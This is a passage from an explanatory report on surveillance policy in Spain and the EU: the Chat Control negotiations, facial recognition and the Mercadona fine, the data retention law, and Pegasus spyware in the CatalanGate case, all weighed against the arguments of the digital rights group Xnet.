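By November the Irish presidency was considering approaching the leaders of Parliament's political groups, bypassing most of Parliament's negotiators, though it denied having contacted the leaders. It had already found compromises with Parliament's lead negotiator, Javier Zarzalejos, but the other groups' negotiators would not support them. Zarzalejos is a Spanish conservative, and EDRi had warned in 2025 that he still wanted scanning measures. Xnet therefore faces support for scanning in both Spain's left-wing government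 and its main opposition party.

The Commission has shifted too. In December 2025, TechRadar reported that the home affairs commissioner, Magnus Brunner, backed Parliament's preference for targeted scanning. A year later, according to the German cable, the Commission complained that Parliament's negotiators were extremely unyielding and said the Council needed to be unusually "robust" with them.

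The governments' ambassadors met on 2 December 2026 to discuss a new mandate. Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, had expected them to approve it. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, confirmed that afternoon that they had met but reported no decision. The next trilogue is on 8 December, and the presidency wants it to be the last. Alexandersson's unnamed source in Brussels says that Lithuania, which takes over the presidency in January, does not intend to spend any energy on the file. If the talks fail, the interim regulation stays in force until April 2028.

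### Levi and Salgado's objections a year later

Their objection to client-side scanning has had the most success. The interim regulation rules out such scanning, and in the spring of 2026 negotiators provisionally agreed to keep encrypted content out of the permanent law. That agreement is now in doubt. The German Bar Association says a new Irish proposal, leaked on 1 December, would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. It fears that companies could then scan messages on users' phones. Scanning would still be voluntary for companies, but users would have no say.

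The objection to mass surveillance has been only partly met. Neither the Council nor Parliament now wants to force companies to search everyone's messages, which was the main danger in 2025. But companies may still search the unencrypted messages of people who are not under suspicion, and the Council wants to make that permission permanent. This leaves the decision to companies such as Google and Meta rather than to governments, although the campaign also opposes the power of large technology companies.

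The complaint about exempt government accounts does not apply to the interim regulation, which has no such exemption. The complaint about small companies is now a stronger objection to Parliament's plan than to the Council's. A small firm can decline voluntary scanning at no cost, but a compulsory order, even one limited to suspects, could apply to firms such as the German email provider Posteo, as Meister points out.

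The prevention measures Levi and Salgado demand fall mostly under a different law, a directive updating the criminal law on child sexual abuse. EU negotiators reached a separate deal on it in June 2026. The Commission's 2024 proposal for the directive came close to what they ask for. It would oblige professionals who work closely with children to report suspected abuse, and require governments to promote training for teachers, police officers and others likely to meet victims. Even if the final text includes those duties, Spain will have to pay for the training.

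## Facial recognition, stored communications data and spyware in Spain

Chat Control is still a proposal, but Spain has already experienced the other kinds of surveillance that Xnet opposes. Xnet spent years attacking the law on stored phone and internet records, but its work on facial recognition consists mainly of a letter, a coalition and one public debate. Levi and Salgado have added little on spyware beyond the phrase "Pegasus for everyone".

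### How a camera recognises a face

A facial recognition system finds a face in the camera image and straightens it. A neural network then turns the face into a template, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Engineers train the network so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. The software compares the new template with a stored one and reports a match if their similarity score is above a chosen threshold.

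*Facial Recognition as a Security Tool* (2025) distinguishes verification from identification. Verification compares one face with one template, usually with the person's consent, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. In remote biometric identification, a security camera compares each passer-by with a whole database, and the passer-by may not know.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100,000 people walk through a station in a day and ten of them are on a police list:

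| Threshold | Listed people found | Listed people missed | Other people wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 1 | about 1,000 |
| Medium | 8 | 2 | about 100 |
| High | 6 | 4 | about 1 |

With the low threshold, police would have to check about 1,000 innocent people to find nine of the ten suspects. With the high one, they would rarely check an innocent person but would miss four suspects. Better software improves the results at every threshold, but someone still has to choose which threshold to use.

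The same threshold can also produce more false matches for some groups than for others. If a network was trained on few faces from a group, it may give two strangers from that group a high similarity score. M. Àngels Barbarà, then head of the Catalan data protection authority, said in 2021 that the technology was ten times less reliable for women, young people and Black people. The difference depends heavily on the product. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common in some groups than in others, but it detected no such gap in some of the most accurate identification systems.

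### Levi's objection and the Mercadona case

Barbarà was speaking at a debate in Barcelona on 30 June 2021, where Levi made her clearest statement on the subject. According to APDCAT, the Catalan authority that organised the debate, Levi said it was hard to find a case in which facial recognition is compatible with data minimisation, the GDPR principle that nobody should collect more personal data than a task requires. Xnet's *Report and Legislative Proposals on Institutionalised Abuses in Privacy and Data Protection* (2020) had already applied the principle to more ordinary matters, such as offices that ask callers to identify themselves before telling them the opening hours.

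Carles Fernández, technical director of the facial recognition company Herta Security, said the EU's draft AI law was right to set conditions for responsible use of the technology instead of banning it. Police could then use it in emergencies or to find missing people, with a judge's permission and human supervision. His company has an interest in that outcome, but a parent whose child has disappeared in a crowd might well agree with him.

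Xnet also published an open letter asking the Spanish government to set up a commission of enquiry into a moratorium on the public and private use of facial recognition. *Facial recognition tools and their usage in Spain* (Notes de Seguretat, 2021) appears to summarise this petition, although it does not mention Xnet. The petitioners feared that, without a specific law, the rules would follow what companies and police were already doing. They also objected to the use of software to judge people by their features, for example by treating someone as likely to default because others who look like her have defaulted. Xnet is also listed among the organisations behind Reclaim Your Face, a European campaign against biometric mass surveillance.

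In 2020 the supermarket chain Mercadona installed facial recognition in 48 shops to detect people whom courts had banned from entering. The system had to scan everyone who came in, including children, to recognise them. Mercadona said that if a person did not match, it deleted their data within a fraction of a second.

The AEPD rejected that defence because a court order against one shoplifter could not justify processing the faces of all the other customers. In July 2021, the month after the debate, it fined Mercadona €3.15 million, which fell to €2.52 million because the company paid early. Of the original sum, €500,000 was for breaking the minimisation rule, so the regulator agreed with Levi on this use of the technology.

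### What the police may do

Police investigations come under a separate EU directive with a looser version of the minimisation rule. Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has also banned police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people; to try to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; or to look for a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

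A court or an independent authority has to approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first but must ask for approval within 24 hours. They can rely on an exception only if their country has a law that allows it.

The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage. Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, an Italian university, explains that the Act permits these searches in limited cases with strong privacy safeguards and classes the systems as high-risk. But the EU has postponed the duties for such high-risk systems until December 2027. Recording everyone and letting police search the faces later could threaten anonymity almost as much as live facial recognition.

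Spain's Organic Law 7/2021 allows police to process biometric data when strictly necessary. It predates the AI Act by three years and does not set out the approval procedure that the Act requires for live identification. Spain had earlier considered much broader use. *Vigilancia hi-tech en tiempos del COVID-19* (Miralles, Campisi and Díaz, 2021) describes a government resolution of July 2020 that let police install facial recognition and equipment that detects mobile phones at the entrances to mass events, to alert officers to anyone wanted by the courts. The AI Act would now rule out a live search for such a broad group, because many of those people would not be suspects in a crime the Act lists.

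### A year of everyone's phone records

Spain's data retention law, Law 25/2007, requires phone companies to store communications metadata, which they produce anyway, for 12 months. For a mobile call, this includes the two numbers, the subscribers' names and addresses, the time and length of the call, the identity of the phones and the cell where the call began. For internet access, it includes the user's IP address and the times of connection. According to the law's preamble, published in Spain's official gazette (BOE, 2007), the data never reveal the content of a communication.

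Police can obtain the records only with a judge's permission and only for serious crimes. Their best argument for storing everybody's data is that nobody knows in advance whose data they will need. If someone disappears in March and the police find a body in August, records from March can show which phones were nearby. An order in August to start preserving a suspect's data would come too late. In *Consecuencias de la anulación de la Directiva europea de conservación de metadatos*, Luna Zambrana (2022) calls the loss of the EU rules a crossroads in the fight against serious crime.

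Those rules came from a 2006 directive that required every member state to make companies keep metadata for six months to two years. The EU Court of Justice struck it down on 8 April 2014. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but objected that the directive covered practically everyone, including people with no connection to any crime and those bound by professional secrecy, such as lawyers. The directive also lacked clear limits on access to the data and did not require a court or independent body to approve access first.

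Spain's law survived because striking down a directive does not automatically cancel the national laws that implement it. In its *Respuesta del Gobierno* (2017) to Artemi Rallo, a Socialist deputy and former head of the AEPD, the Spanish Government argued that the law had its own privacy and security protections and put access under a judge's control. It added that no ruling had found the law unconstitutional, and that EU countries should change their laws together.

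The point about judges is a good answer to the Court's criticism of access, but not to its criticism of storage, because a company has already recorded a year of a customer's contacts and movements before any judge sees the case. In its Tele2 judgment of 21 December 2016, the Court ruled that EU law forbids national rules requiring general and indiscriminate data retention to fight crime. Five months later, the government replied only that ministries and regulators should study the judgment.

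### Xnet's campaign against the retention law

Xnet had reacted much faster. Its *Agenda Digital 2017* (2017) called the judgment a "death sentence" for the Spanish law and accused the government of looking the other way since 2014. Xnet delivered the document to parliamentary groups and the ministry responsible for digital policy. Its member Alfonso Sánchez told La Marea (2017) that getting the law annulled was the most urgent task in Spain. Xnet had understood the Court's decision correctly, but Spain did not act on it as quickly as Xnet expected.

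Xnet (2017) also asked the AEPD to examine the law and do what it could to have it corrected or annulled. The agency can advise the government and fine those who misuse data, but it cannot strike down an act of parliament. Xnet complained that Spain was pressing for more data retention in EU negotiations on a new privacy regulation.

In June 2018 Xnet and 61 other organisations, community networks and academics wrote to the European Commission. Their letter, *Application of the Tele2 Sverige/Watson Jurisprudence Throughout Europe* (2018), stated that at least 17 member states still required blanket data retention. The signatories announced formal complaints in 11 countries, including Spain, and asked the Commission to take governments that broke the rules to court. The letter does not identify who filed the Spanish complaint, so only the signature can be confidently credited to Xnet.

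In 2017 Xnet, Privacy International and 30 other groups wrote to oversight bodies in more than 40 countries to ask how governments share intelligence. Xnet sent the Spanish letters to the interior committees of both houses of parliament and to the Ombudsman. It argued that a state could use a secret sharing agreement to get around its own limits on surveillance. An intelligence service that is not allowed to collect certain data could, for instance, receive it from an ally. Xnet contributed to the 2018 report on weak oversight that grew out of this campaign.

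The Court has since allowed some exceptions. In 2020 it accepted that a state may temporarily require general retention when it faces a serious threat to national security, and may require companies to keep the IP addresses of all internet connections to fight serious crime. For other metadata in criminal cases, it still required retention to be limited, such as to a particular group of people or area.

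The Commission began work on a new EU law in 2025 by calling for evidence for an impact assessment, the study that precedes a proposal. The American digital rights group EFF replied with its *Submission to the European Commission's Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment* (2025). A new law could settle what companies must store across the EU, but the Court would judge it by the same standard as the directive it struck down. Requiring a judge to approve access to the data would not by itself meet that standard.

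### What Pegasus does to a phone

Spyware such as Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, bypasses both the phone company and encryption by attacking the phone itself. SHARE Foundation's *A Privacy Nightmare* (2025) describes the main components of such systems. An exploit breaks in through a software flaw, often one the phone's manufacturer does not know about. An agent, the program left on the phone, collects the data. A command-and-control server sends the agent instructions and receives the data.

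Some spyware infects a phone when its owner clicks on a link in a text message. *Diana Riba*, a page about a Catalan member of the European Parliament by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, shows this kind of message. "Zero-click" attacks need no action from the owner, so even a careful user has little chance of avoiding them.

Once installed, Pegasus can copy messages, photos, passwords and location data, and turn on the microphone and camera. It can read Signal and WhatsApp chats on the phone despite their end-to-end encryption. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) cites reports that Paragon's rival product, Graphite, gives access to messaging apps rather than to everything on the phone.

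### Who spied on the Catalans

In April 2022, Citizen Lab's *CatalanGate* identified at least 65 people targeted or infected with spyware. Attackers used Pegasus against 63 of them and Candiru, another Israeli product, against four; two people were targeted with both. The targets included Catalan presidents, members of the European Parliament, lawyers, activists and some of their relatives.

The researchers worked with Catalan civil society groups to find possible victims. With the possible victims' consent, they looked for text messages with links to known Pegasus websites and for traces of the spyware in data from the phones. This let them separate attempted attacks from successful ones, and they concluded that Pegasus had infected the phones of at least 51 people. They probably missed some, since their methods worked better on iPhones than on Android phones, which are more common in Spain.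 They did not formally attribute the attacks to a government, but said that strong circumstantial evidence pointed to the Spanish authorities.

Olivas Osuna, a political scientist in Madrid, criticises almost every stage of this work in *The Pegasus spyware scandal* (2023). He says that nobody independently validated the report, that Citizen Lab was too confident in a method that could produce false positives, and that it left the fieldwork to an inexperienced political activist with a conflict of interest. Citizen Lab corrected one case in December 2022. Amnesty International had checked a sample of the results, which is useful but less thorough than an outside examination of every phone.

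The way the study recruited victims is a weakness for estimating how common spyware is in Spain, because people close to the independence movement were much more likely to have their phones checked. But this bias would not cause false detections of Pegasus on individual phones, and the Spanish state soon confirmed part of the story.

In May 2022, Paz Esteban, then director of Spain's National Intelligence Centre (CNI), told a closed parliamentary committee that the service had spied on 18 people linked to the independence movement, with a Supreme Court judge's approval. The government dismissed her days later. One of the 18 was Pere Aragonès, who became Catalan president in 2021. According to ElNacional.cat, a Catalan news site, the government admitted that the CNI had infected his phone and spied on him from 2019 to March 2020. The service suspected him of coordinating the groups behind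 pro-independence protests and road blockades, which he denies.

Even if all 18 were among Citizen Lab's 65, 47 people would still have no official explanation. ElNacional.cat reports that an expert study submitted to a court attributes the wider campaign to the CNI and calls the spying illegal. The study is evidence from one side of the case, not a court finding.

On 2 May 2022 the government announced that Pegasus had also infected the phones of the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and the defence minister, Margarita Robles, in 2021. Investigators later found it on the phone of the interior minister, Fernando Grande-Marlaska, whose ministry went on to argue against end-to-end encryption. Nobody has established who was responsible for the infections.

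### Courts without answers

The National Court opened an investigation into the attacks on the ministers but shelved it in July 2023 because Israel did not answer its requests for help. ElNacional.cat's *The specter of Pegasus returns* (2024) reports that the court reopened the case in April 2024 after receiving new data from France. The judge shelved it again in January 2026, citing Israel's failure to cooperate.

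Several Barcelona courts are handling the Catalan complaints. One complaint concerns three phones belonging to people linked to Òmnium Cultural, a large pro-independence association. According to Mysterium VPN, a company that sells privacy software, judges have ordered that case to be reopened. They found signs of unauthorised access to the phones and said the expert evidence did not rule out the CNI. They want the investigating court to ask the government to declassify the relevant CNI documents, and to ask Israel for NSO's records.

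The same company cites the human rights group Irídia, which says Spanish courts repeatedly failed to carry out requests for evidence from Luxembourg, where NSO has had subsidiaries. Some lines of inquiry expired as a result. The victims therefore depend on a foreign state that has refused to help the prime minister's investigators, and on the Spanish government, which would have to release its own secrets.

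### "Pegasus for everyone"

Levi and Salgado used the phrase in September 2025 about the Danish draft of Chat Control, which would have forced encrypted apps to scan messages on the user's phone. Levi and Salgado wrote that governments, instead of trying to prevent another Pegasus scandal, were preparing one for the whole population. The two systems compare as follows:

| | Pegasus in Spain | Scanning under the Danish draft |
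|---|---|---|
| Whom does it target? | People chosen one by one | All users of a service under an order |
| What does it read? | Nearly everything on the phone, plus live sound and video | Images, videos and links, to look for CSAM |
| Who learns of it? | The spy; the victim only by chance or a forensic test | Users know the service scans; the company, the EU Centre and police can see reported material |
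| Who authorises it? | A Supreme Court judge, for each of the 18 acknowledged targets | A court or independent body, for a whole service |

The comparison is strongest on where the search happens. Both systems get around encryption by examining messages on the phone, and the owner can't control what the software looks for. The point about scale is also fair. Governments pay heavily for Pegasus, and its operators need time to go through what it collects, which limits the number of victims. Once a scanner is part of a popular app, checking another million people costs very little.

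The comparison between client-side scanning and Pegasus does not hold for the amount of data each collects. If a scanner finds no match, it does not send the user's photos to anyone, while a Pegasus operator can read a victim's medical records or listen to a conversation in the bedroom. Client-side scanning would also have had a public legal basis, whereas Pegasus depends on the victim not knowing about it.

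The authorisation row is the most awkward for Levi and Salgado. They object to Chat Control mainly because it would search people's messages without an individual court decision, but a court had authorised the spying on Aragonès's phone. Xnet's demand for individual warrants would therefore have stopped the Danish plan but not the use of Pegasus against Aragonès, which is the best-documented case in Spain. Preventing that would have required a stricter judge, or a law limiting what spyware may take even from a suspect.
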